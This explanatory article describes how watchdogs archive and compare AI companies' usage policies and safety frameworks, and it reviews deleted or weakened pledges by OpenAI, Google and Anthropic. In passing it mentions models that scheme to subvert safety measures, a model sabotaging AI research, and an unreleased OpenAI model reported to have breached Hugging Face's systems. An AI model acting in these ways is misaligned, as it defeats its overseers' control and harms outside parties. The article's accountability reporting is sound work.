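# Monitoring AI companies' policy pages for silent edits and dropped commitments

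## How company policy pages are archived, compared and read

Companies that develop large AI models publish rules for their customers and promises about their own conduct, and they can change both at any time. A few nonprofits, researchers and journalists save dated copies of these texts, compare each version with the one before, and report what the company removed, weakened or never carried out. Consumer groups and academics tracked social media platforms' terms of service in the same way well before people began tracking AI companies' policies.

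The monitors read three kinds of text. A usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with a company's models. A safety framework describes how the company will test its models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Commitment pages, often written as lists of principles, contain voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires the company to make.

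Companies can change any of these texts without an outsider's agreement. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), Gallagher describes how companies write their own safety rules and judge their own performance, while any firm that slows down loses ground to its competitors. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them (the Seoul commitments), but each kept control of its own framework's wording. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, makes publishing and following a framework a legal duty for large developers, but still leaves most of the content to them.

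There is a reasonable case for that freedom. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that the technology moves too fast for lawmakers to fix the best standards. A framework that nobody revised would also soon describe tests for models no longer in use. A changed page is therefore not evidence of bad faith, and it helps to be exact about what, if anything, went wrong. A silent edit is a change that a company makes to a public policy text without saying what changed. A dropped commitment is a promise that the company has deleted or weakened, whether or not it announced the change. An unkept commitment is a promise that is still in the text but that the company did not carry out. Comparing versions can uncover silent edits and dropped commitments, but not unkept commitments, because the text may not have changed.

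### Who keeps watch

Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that combines monitoring with public campaigns. According to its launch post, the group modelled itself on animal welfare organisations that had won pledges on cage-free eggs by threatening to expose food companies that fell short of their customers' expectations. Its first large campaign called on Cognition, a startup selling an autonomous coding agent, to release a safety policy. Cognition had published none and did not answer the group's emails. The Midas Project now runs Watchtower, a dashboard that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them, and the Seoul Tracker, which follows the promises made in Seoul. The group is open about its advocacy. It lists countering "corporate propaganda" among its aims, and at the launch Johnston disclosed that he sat on the board of PauseAI, which campaigns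 to halt the development of the most powerful systems.

Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) launched AI Lab Watch, a scorecard he ran alone, on 30 April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he described it as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He listed actions that AI companies could take to improve safety, gathered public information on what they were doing, and scored them. He later rebuilt the site from scratch, and said in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Scores varied widely by subject, with the best company getting 70% for safety research and none getting more than 8% for preparing against models that scheme to subvert safety measures. He announced on the home page, without giving a reason, that he had stopped maintaining the site as of September 2025 and might return to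 it or hand it to someone else. According to his current profile on a discussion forum, he now researches priorities for philanthropy, and AI Lab Watch is previous work.

Open Terms Archive, an open-source project that records the terms of online services, copies policy pages most regularly. Its current generative AI collection began on 11 November 2025. In late November 2026 it was checking 56 documents from 12 services twice a day from a server in Bremen, and the university in that city reuses the data in an archive of platform policies. According to Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, students at the Sciences Po law clinic in Paris started an older, much wider collection in September 2023 to see how AI services adapted to draft laws, and volunteers took it over when the research project ended. That collection covered 48 services and 141 documents by the time tracking stopped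 on 1 December 2025, so its record of small AI companies' terms ends there.

Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built a Transparency Hub that detects and downloads new versions of company policies and lets users compare them over time and across platforms. ConductAtlas, a commercial firm, covers 59 AI platforms in its *AI governance observatory* and sells alerts and analysis to legal and compliance teams.

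### From a list of addresses to a diff

Monitoring starts with a list of web addresses, which takes more thought to draw up than it seems. A company may state the same promise in a policy, a help page and a blog post, so the list needs all three. If the company publishes its safety framework as a PDF, the list needs the addresses of both the file and the page that links to it. If the company moves a document and the old address redirects to the home page, a careless tracker may wrongly report a deletion.

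Software then fetches every address on a schedule and stores each result as a snapshot, which is a dated copy of a page or document. More frequent checks date a change more precisely. Checking twice a day places an edit within a window of about twelve hours. For 56 documents, that means 112 fetches a day, or about 41,000 a year, and nearly all of them will match the previous copy. A careful monitor keeps the raw file exactly as the server delivered it and asks a public archive to take its own copy at the same time, because readers would otherwise have to trust the monitor's copy.

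Next the software removes menus, cookie banners, footers, links to other articles and anything else that isn't policy. Someone has to specify which part of each page to keep. When the company redesigns its site, that instruction stops working, and the cleaned text comes back empty or full of navigation links. This happens often enough that Open Terms Archive lists restoring failing documents as a job for contributors. Harvard's lab uses AI to check the quality of new captures.

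The remaining text goes into a diff, a comparison that marks what was added, removed or moved. A common method breaks both versions into words and looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. It treats that sequence as unchanged. Any other words count as removed if they are in the old version and as added if they are in the new one. If a paragraph moves from the bottom of the page to the top, it no longer fits the common order, so a basic diff reports it as removed in one place and added in another.

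Take an invented company with a safety page of 400 words. In June it tidies the page up. It moves a paragraph of 45 words to the top, writes "systems" for "models" in nine places elsewhere, rewords two headings and changes the date. The diff shows 120 changed words:

| What the company did | Words removed | Words added |
|---|---|---|
| Moved a paragraph to the top | 45 | 45 |
| Wrote "systems" for "models" nine times | 9 | 9 |
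| Reworded two headings | 4 | 4 |
| Changed the date | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

The moved paragraph used to contain the sentence "We will publish the results of our safety tests before each major release." That sentence now begins "We may publish." The first diff doesn't highlight the changed word because it shows the old paragraph as one block of removed text and the new paragraph as one block of added text. To find the change, the monitor has to pair the two blocks and run a second diff on them alone, which shows that only one word was replaced.

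Discarding noise is therefore the riskiest step to automate. Most detected changes are trivial. In May 2026 ConductAtlas logged that OpenAI had removed the words "Services agreement |" from the header of its business terms and adjusted the formatting of three links in another document. A filter that ignores very small changes would remove such entries, but it would also remove the swap of "will" for "may", one word in 400. A better filter looks for words such as "will", "must", "may", "should", "never", "before" and "where appropriate" in edits of any size, though a person still has to read the sentence.

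### Reading the change

In the reading test, the reader identifies what the text forbade or promised before the edit, what it forbids or promises now, and who may now do something that would previously have broken the rule. On the invented page, the company had committed to publishing test results before each major release. It now only keeps the option to publish them, so it may release a model without publishing any.

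Asking who gains freedom from an edit is useful because the answer depends on the kind of text. Deleting a prohibition from a usage policy, as OpenAI did in January 2024 with its blanket ban on military uses, frees the company's customers, and perhaps lets the company accept customers it would have had to refuse. The company frees itself when it deletes a line from a safety framework or commitment page, as Google did in February 2025 with its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The same questions apply to additions, because a new clause such as "unless a competitor has already released a comparable model" can void a promise without removing any of its words. A sentence missing from one page may have moved to another, so the monitor should search the company's other documents before reporting a dropped commitment.

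ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026), for example, records that on 24 May 2026 it detected a shorter version of OpenAI's safety page, with three sentences removed and three modified. The removed sentences dealt with safety testing and real-world feedback. ConductAtlas rated the change low in severity and neutral in direction because the shorter text still described the same practices. That may well be right, but it depends on whether the old sentences made a definite commitment or only described what OpenAI does. Readers of the free entry cannot check this, because the full comparison of sentences is available only to subscribers. ConductAtlas also writes for compliance departments, which are concerned first with whether their own obligations have changed, while a public watchdog would care more about OpenAI's obligations.

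Once the monitor has interpreted the text, the next step is to ask the company whether that interpretation is right. The answer can correct a mistake or include statements that comparing texts would not have turned up. After Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, in February 2026, the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that the mode ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. The company mentioned additional safety evaluations only when asked again, and it said they confirmed that the model was safe to launch.

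The monitor then publishes the finding with both snapshots, the dates and times of capture, and the company's reply. Readers need both snapshots, not just the deleted sentence, to check whether an equivalent statement remains elsewhere on the page. ConductAtlas also publishes a cryptographic hash for each version, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. Others can use the hash to check that a stored copy hasn't changed since ConductAtlas published the code, but not to prove that the copy came from the company's server.

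### Four levels of notice

How much notice a company gives of an edit is separate from what it changed. Some companies change the text without telling readers, sometimes leaving the old date in place. Others add a generic note, such as "we have updated this page to make it clearer". A changelog, the company's own list of what it changed and when, gives more detail but can omit the most important change. The fullest notice is a redline, a copy of the document in which the company marks every change.

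For the invented page, a generic note would be "Updated 9 June for readability". An incomplete changelog might accurately list the new headings and the switch from "models" to "systems". A redline would show "will" struck out and "may" beside it. Under the definition used here, the edit is silent in every case except the redline, because only then has the company pointed out the change in substance. The incomplete changelog is arguably worse than no notice, because its detail gives readers who might otherwise have compared the versions a reason not to.

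Before calling an edit silent, a monitor has to check for notices outside the page. Companies also announce changes in blog posts, customer emails and product release notes, and a notice in any of these counts if it describes what changed. An edit is still silent if the company explains it only after a journalist calls.

### What the Wayback Machine proves

Most published comparisons rely at least partly on the Wayback Machine, the public web archive run by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco. Its crawlers save copies of web pages, and anyone can ask it to save a page immediately. Each capture has its own URL, which includes the date and time to the second. A capture is good evidence that a web address delivered that text to the archive's crawler at that time, because the archive has no stake in disputes over the text and the company cannot edit the copy.

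Sites can vary their pages by country or login, so an archived capture does not establish that every visitor saw the same text. Captures also give only a range of dates for an edit. If the last capture with the old wording is from 3 May and the first with the new wording is from 20 June, the company made the change sometime in those 48 days, and the captures don't support the claim that it "deleted the pledge on 20 June". Popular pages may have several captures a day, but an obscure annex to a safety framework can go months without one. These gaps are the main reason to run a tracker on a fixed schedule instead of relying on the archive afterwards.

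Many company sites send the browser a nearly empty file with scripts that fetch the text, so a crawler that does not run the scripts properly saves the page without its text. A less obvious error can occur when an archived page is replayed. The archive assembles the page from files it captured at different times, so text from one month may appear in a layout from another. For any wording that matters, a monitor should check the capture time of the file containing the words as well as the time shown for the page.

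A company can replace a PDF without changing its address or the page that links to it. A tracker that watches only the page won't detect the change, and the archive may hold many captures of the page but only one of the file. To catch these changes, a monitor can fetch the PDF itself on every run and compare its hash with the previous one. A different hash shows that the file has changed, though perhaps only in its hidden data, so the monitor then extracts the text and runs the diff.

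Finally, some sites block crawlers, and others return a page asking visitors to prove they are human. An unattended tracker may store that page as the policy, and the next diff will then show the whole policy deleted. Site owners can also ask the Internet Archive to exclude their pages, which can make older captures unavailable too, so a missing capture is weak evidence. Monitors who expect a dispute keep their own raw copies and save the page in a second archive.

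### The work and its costs

One person with some programming skill can set up a system to fetch and compare pages. Reading the results takes more work. Someone has to notice when a tracker has broken, recognise a weakened obligation in dull prose, know enough about model testing to tell whether a redefined threshold matters, and write to press offices with questions that are hard to evade. Few people have all of these skills, and the demand for them is irregular. For weeks the only changes may be to page footers, and then a company rewrites a framework of several dozen pages on the day it releases a new model.

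The organisations that monitor these pages are small. Johnston was the Midas Project's only employee in October 2025, and the group had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. When it launched, he wrote that some philanthropic institutions find it hard to fund campaigns against AI companies because the work is controversial and risky, and he appealed for small donations and volunteers. AI Lab Watch started without funding and went unmaintained when its author stopped working on it. ConductAtlas covers its costs with subscriptions at $19 and $249 a month, so only subscribers can see the complete diffs.

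Companies can also make monitoring harder. Field (2025) reported in The Verge article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* that on 19 August 2025 a man brought two 15-page subpoenas from OpenAI to Johnston's home in Oklahoma, one for Johnston and one for the Midas Project. OpenAI demanded the names of all the group's funders, with dates and amounts, and all its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. The background was the group's campaign over OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, not its comparisons of policy pages. But the group's files included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and a monitor that cannot protect such people is likely to lose sources.

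OpenAI's stated reason was its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop the conversion. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the explanation given by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon said that several organisations, including the Midas Project, had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition, and that this "raised transparency questions about who was funding them" and whether they were coordinating. He added that demands for "all" documents are standard opening language, which lawyers then negotiate down. Before Kwon gave this explanation, Johnston wrote in a public post that neither he nor his group had any part in the case, and that he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk was not funding them if it had asked only that.

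Kwon's reason explains the questions about Musk, but it explains much less well a demand covering every donor and every document on OpenAI's structure. At least seven nonprofits had reported subpoenas by October 2025, and a judge in the case said in August that the court was reconsidering its earlier permission after seeing how much OpenAI was seeking. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", though The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also quotes his view that Musk was "certainly out to get us".

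Johnston found a lawyer and, as of Field's report, had avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted. He then tried to buy legal insurance for the organisation, but every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as its reason.

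## Pledges deleted from public web pages

Between January 2024 and March 2025, outsiders caught OpenAI, Google and Anthropic removing pledges from public web pages. Journalists reported the first two removals, and the Midas Project found the third. The companies gave different explanations, and Anthropic's pledge may have remained in effect after the company removed the text.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

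Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade any "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. That day the company published a rewritten policy without the words "military and warfare". The new version forbade using the service "to harm yourself or others" and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

*OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* appeared in The Intercept two days later. OpenAI had also changed much of the page's other wording and its layout, so anyone running a diff had to pick three missing words out of a long list of changes. In its own note, OpenAI explained only that the rewrite made the document "clearer" and "more readable". This is a generic note on the scale of notice, so the edit counts as silent.

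OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted a few universal principles that people could easily remember and apply. He declined to say whether the new rule against harm covered all military use. In a second email, which the outlet added to its article on 16 January, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He said the goal of the policy update was to "provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

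His answer leaves room for two readings. OpenAI may have restated an old rule in simpler words, or it may have given itself permission to serve customers whom the old rule shut out. One way to choose between them is to ask what an army could do with ChatGPT under each text, taking the words at face value:

| Use by an army | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a weapon | Forbidden | Forbidden |
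| Running command and control systems | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Building tools to defend its networks | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Processing procurement orders | Forbidden | Allowed |

Only the change in the first row could be purely a clarification. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the narrower wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as its tools weren't directly involved in developing weapons. She thought it would be disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the command systems around it. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written a paper on such risks with OpenAI researchers, saw a shift from safety towards legality, since much military activity is lawful.

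The other reading has some support, because the rewrite evidently brought the policy closer to what OpenAI already tolerated. In 2023, OpenAI refused to say whether it would enforce the old ban on military use, and US military personnel appeared to be using some custom chatbots on its site for paperwork. DARPA also announced in August 2023, five months before the policy changed, that OpenAI would support its competition for AI security tools. Even so, the new policy permitted conduct that the old one had forbidden.

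OpenAI's later military work is further evidence that the edit is better described as permission. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, to improve systems that defend against drones, and described the work as defensive. In June 2025 the Defense Department announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million for prototypes that would serve "warfighting" as well as administration. Under the old wording, OpenAI would have had to make an exception for that contract or ignore its own policy. The two versions of the page don't show why OpenAI made the edit or whether it was already planning for such contracts in January 2024, and Felix's email mentions only the cybersecurity work.

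### Google's list of things it would not do

Google's pledge was older and narrower. In 2018 its employees protested against the company's work analysing drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to identify targets. Google withdrew from the project, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. A section headed "AI applications we will not pursue" ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons designed to hurt people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

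The section was still on Google's page on 30 January 2025 but was gone on 4 February. The new text referred to appropriate human oversight and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A reader could have checked a proposed project against the old list and got a fairly definite answer, whereas the new wording leaves that judgement to Google.

Bloomberg and The Washington Post both reported the change, and accounts differ on which noticed it first. For Bloomberg's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Love, Solon and Alba (2025) relied on screenshots of the old page. When they asked Google for comment, a spokesperson sent them a blog post the company had published that day. In the post, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Google senior vice president James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI development and that like-minded companies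 and governments should build AI that "supports national security". They also pointed to global competition for AI leadership.

Google's post did not mention the abandoned promises, according to an AFP report published by Fortune as *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google gave more notice than OpenAI had, because it announced its new principles and came close to giving a reason for them. The announcement most resembles an incomplete changelog. The edit was still silent, because someone who read only the post would not have learned that Google had ever ruled out weapons work.

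Fortune noted that Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks before the edit, and that Trump had quickly rescinded Joe Biden's order requiring AI companies to share certain safety test results. Love and colleagues described the edit as part of a wider shift in company policies, alongside cuts to diversity programmes at Meta and Amazon. Either may have mattered, but timing alone is weak evidence of motive. The blog post is better evidence because Google's own executives signed it, and it suggests that the company wanted more freedom to do national security work. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that Google would now probably work directly on technology that can kill people.

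Google's known contracts do not show whether she was right. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million, and in December the department made Google's Gemini models available to its staff through an internal site, GenAI.mil. But a general chatbot for soldiers and civil servants would have been acceptable under the 2018 principles, which never excluded military customers. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use but kept its ban on weapons, whereas Google dropped its ban on weapons. A large defence contract is therefore strong evidence of the effect of OpenAI's edit but weak evidence of the effect of Google's. To show that Google had acted on its edit, a monitor would need evidence of a weapons or surveillance project that the old list ruled out, and companies rarely describe such projects on public pages.

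### Anthropic and the White House commitments

In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and other companies agreed to voluntary commitments proposed by the Biden administration. These included testing systems before release, protecting sensitive AI data and developing ways to watermark AI-generated content. Anthropic reported on its progress on a page called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments", which it later renamed the Transparency Hub.

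In early March 2025, the Midas Project wrote on X that Anthropic's 2023 commitments had disappeared from a page on the company's website. People of Color in Tech reported in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) that the missing text included promises to share information on AI risks across the industry and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic left its pledges on AI-generated sexual abuse images in place.

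Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in the thread that "this isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion". He added that the company was working on a fix and continued to follow the commitments. People of Color in Tech took this to mean that the removal was unintentional, but in the words it quotes, Clark denied only that the company's position had changed.

The Midas Project and Anthropic could both be right. The Midas Project correctly reported that the text had gone, but that text described how Anthropic was keeping a promise it had made in 2023, in a joint announcement with the White House. Anthropic had not yet dropped the commitment, because deleting the description did not withdraw the promise, and a founder then repeated it in public. Google, by contrast, deleted the pledge itself and did not say that the pledge still held.

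It still matters where a promise appears. Clark's reply is in a social media thread, where few customers or officials will look for it, and a tracker of policy pages will not detect it if Anthropic later changes its mind. Anthropic also explained the edit only after the Midas Project had complained. The case therefore ranks lowest for notice, below OpenAI's and Google's, although Anthropic may have given up less than either company.

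Anthropic last updated the Transparency Hub on 23 July 2026. It now arranges the page by topic and names the related pledges under each heading, including the Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct and the White House pledges on image-based sexual abuse. It does not name the 2023 commitments under any heading. This is limited evidence that Anthropic deleted them, because the page has a separate list of voluntary commitments at the bottom, and a plain-text copy can miss the list's contents.

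Much of what the 2023 text covered still appears in another form. Anthropic describes its part in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which companies share information about risks, and reports doing research on discriminatory model outputs. Both statements describe current practice. Anthropic could therefore end the research next year and correct the page without breaking its word, which it could not do if it had committed to the research. Comparing versions of the page does not show how much of this work Anthropic actually does.

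Anthropic also links at the foot of the page to archived copies for each half-year since January 2025. These help anyone who started watching late, and few outsiders could have kept such an orderly record. But the archive has only one copy for every six months, so it could not by itself show what happened in March 2025.

### A usage policy changed with five weeks' notice

By contrast, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, summarised the changes and gave 12 November as the date they would take effect, which left customers 35 days to read them. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) similarly announced changes on 15 August that took effect on 15 September. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) has an effective date and a link to the previous version at the top. Customers can also use Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center* to get an email when the policy changes.

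Anthropic said that most of the changes clarified existing rules, but some removed restrictions. In *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, the trade journalist Luis Rijo (2026) compared the 2025 and 2026 texts and found that the newer one no longer included a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Rijo also reports that Anthropic no longer lists automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use. Under the earlier policy, publishers had to have a person review such content and had to disclose that AI was involved.

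The new list is more specific than the old one in other respects. Anthropic replaced seven broad categories with eleven named areas, such as credit, insurance and employment, and added six categories of physical action for equipment connected to Claude. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide for product teams, relays Anthropic's position that the duties attached to high-risk uses have not changed. Even if the duties are the same, they no longer apply to the same people. Publishers of automated news articles are now free of two obligations, which a reader who checked only the description of the duties would not notice.

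Other edits favour Anthropic. Previously, it could suspend or terminate a customer's access if it learned that the customer had violated the policy. Now it can act if it suspects a violation, although Rijo notes that it also added milder responses, including a warning. Even a true clarification can have consequences because, as Cornelißen points out, a team's clients or its own lawyers can hold the team to a rule once it is stated explicitly.

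Anthropic gave much more notice than OpenAI did in 2024. Its announcement works as a changelog, although the company chose which changes to highlight. Anthropic did not publish a redline, but the old text stays online, so anyone can produce one in a few minutes. The advance notice is as useful as the archive because customers and critics can object before the rules take effect, whereas the people who noticed OpenAI's and Google's deletions could only report them afterwards.

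### What government contracts can change

Anthropic's 2026 *Usage Policy* contains one of the broadest weapons bans that any of these pages has carried. It forbids customers to design or test weapons, develop or operate targeting or fire-control software, or put weapons on drones. It also forbids tracking people without their consent, and lists battlefield management as an example.

Before listing these prohibitions, however, Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with some government customers that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities", if Anthropic judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards to be adequate. A monitor can therefore record exactly what the public page forbids and still not know what a particular ministry or army may do, because its contract could be stricter or looser without any change to the page. The same gap affects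 the OpenAI and Google cases, since a usage policy or a list of principles does not reveal the terms on which the Defense Department buys their models.

A dispute in early 2026 made some of those terms public. According to Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026), an opinion piece sharply critical of the government, Anthropic did not want its AI to make kill decisions without human oversight, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The AI Safety Newsletter cited a legal analysis that called the designation a questionable use of a power meant for foreign adversaries, not for contract disputes. Outsiders learned about Anthropic's limit because the dispute was public. A diff of the usage policy would not have shown a private agreement on different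 terms.

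## Rewritten safety frameworks and what their changelogs leave out

A usage policy consists mostly of flat rules, so when a company drops a prohibition, a phrase or sentence usually disappears. But the promises in a safety framework are conditional. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to release a model that reached a capability threshold (a set level of dangerous ability), or train stronger ones, without matching safeguards. How strict this promise was depended on how other parts of the document defined the ability, the tests that could rule it out, and the attackers the safeguards had to stop. Anthropic could therefore lower the requirement by changing a definition, without changing the wording of the promise.

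Anthropic's rewrite of October 2024, version 2.0, shows how closely a monitor has to read. A model able to copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stricter safeguards under the 2023 text, but only more testing and faster preparation under version 2.0. Anthropic also lengthened the gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. Stein-Perlman compared the old and new wording in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) and found the new interval looser than it looked, because Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full round was due. If it checked after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, it could exceed six months without breaking its promise. Careful readers also make mistakes with these documents. Stein-Perlman accused Anthropic of misdescribing one of its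 thresholds, then withdrew the charge after others went through the definitions with him.

### A redefined insider

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The third, ASL-3, includes a security standard for preventing theft of model weights, the files that make up a trained model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Eight days before the release, it had rewritten a footnote to the security standard. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, pointed out the change.

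In the March version, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. In the May version, it promised controls only against "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from people without access to "systems that process model weights".

| Employee | March 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access to these systems and cannot request it | Covered | Covered |
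| Has access, or can request it for a limited time | Covered | Not covered |
| Is highly sophisticated and compromised by a state | Not covered | Not covered |

The table makes the March text look slightly stricter than it was, since the word "most" already gave Anthropic some room. The May footnote calls the people in the second row "sophisticated", which suggests skill, but defines them entirely by their access. Both versions include "internal employees" in the main list of attackers that the standard must stop, so someone who read only the body of the policy would have seen no change.

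On its version history page, Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and accurately stated whom it now excluded. Greenblatt described the weakening as quiet, but under the definition used here it was a dropped commitment rather than a silent edit, because Anthropic disclosed it, even while playing it down. Whether the change was minor depends on how many employees fall into the second row. Greenblatt pointed out that outsiders did not know the number and guessed that it could be a large share of technical staff.

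Anthropic gave its reason in a changelog entry that is still in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). On weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's refusals) was more likely to cause this than theft. It said the few employees who could steal the weights did not change that risk much. For models that could automate AI research, it was worried about sabotage by the model itself. Greenblatt replied that thieves might want a valuable model for other reasons and that the weights could then spread. He also argued that the standard had to be adequate for every model up to the next threshold, and that AI might be speeding up AI research considerably by then.

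His more serious concern was about the preceding days. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic decided that it could not rule out the threshold. If the security it had ready met only the new standard, Anthropic had been breaking its own policy until the edit. Greenblatt also listed innocent explanations:

- Anthropic may have met the old standard for a while with measures too costly to keep up, or deleted weights held outside secure storage.
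- A late security assessment may have found a weakness, which Anthropic then covered with temporary measures.
- Anthropic may have made its decision about the model only after the edit, though that would have left about a week before release.

The two footnotes prove that Anthropic lowered the standard. That it had failed to comply earlier is only inferred from the timing, which also fits the innocent explanations. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's next major rewrite of the policy, later said that some people had thought the goal was to stop even technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others had understood a lower bar. He considered the higher bar unrealistic in the time available. His account makes it more plausible that people inside Anthropic disagreed about the standard, but it also suggests that the company would have struggled to meet the old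 text on a strict reading.

Outsiders could debate this change because Anthropic published a redline of it. Without the redline, someone would have had to notice one rewritten footnote in a policy of about twenty pages.

### A removal listed in only one changelog

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day Opus 4 was released, freelance journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company had reached ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to its October 2024 rewrite.

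After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely included the response and pointed out that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the threshold, which the current policy lacked. Part of the confusion arose because the definition of "ASL" had also changed. In 2023 it referred to both models and safeguards, but since October 2024 it has referred only to safeguards, so "define ASL-4" no longer meant quite the same thing.

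On the web page, Anthropic summarised its 31 March 2025 revision as two changes to its thresholds and a new commitment to reconsider all of them whenever it upgrades its safeguards. In the changelog at the back of the policy, Anthropic also wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the old commitment, because thresholds do not naturally come in neat levels. The page linked to a redline PDF that contained this explanation, and Lovely also had to amend the article's point about notice to say so.

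Anthropic had disclosed the removal and given a reason, but its web summary mentioned only a commitment it had added, not the one it had dropped. Watchdogs can avoid Lovely's difficulty by reading every changelog a company keeps, including those inside PDFs, before reporting that it left something out. They also need to state exactly what is missing. Anthropic could easily rebut the claim that it had not defined ASL-4, but it had confirmed in writing that it dropped its promise to define the tests in advance.

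### OpenAI's list of changes

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised a sharper focus on the most important risks, stronger requirements for reducing them and clearer guidance on testing. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision also loosened a commitment. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model posing more than a "medium" risk, but the new text left room for releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. Safety experts were divided, and several praised OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily.

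In 2023, OpenAI promised to run its risk tests on fine-tuned versions of its models as well, meaning versions given further training for a particular purpose. A bad actor could use such training to bring out abilities that the standard model doesn't show. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company now required these tests only for models whose weights it planned to release, and that it had left this out of its list of changes. He accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary, but he wanted OpenAI to be open about backing away from them. If he was right about the list, this was both a dropped commitment and a silent edit, even though OpenAI had announced the revision itself prominently.

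OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the decision to two events. OpenAI had determined that its upcoming system Astra might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the AI model host Hugging Face's systems. These are good reasons to revise a framework, but the timing raises the same difficulty as Anthropic's footnote, because the company was rewriting its rules while a model might have been triggering them. The advance notice at least let monitors save the old text and work out what it required for Astra.

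### A pause promise dropped in the open

Anthropic dropped a much larger commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, released on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, it had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it had to. Anthropic (2026) explained its reasoning for the change in a post the same day.

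Anthropic's main argument, which is still in the policy's introduction, is that the danger to society depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore moved its most demanding safeguards, including protection of model weights against state attackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors.

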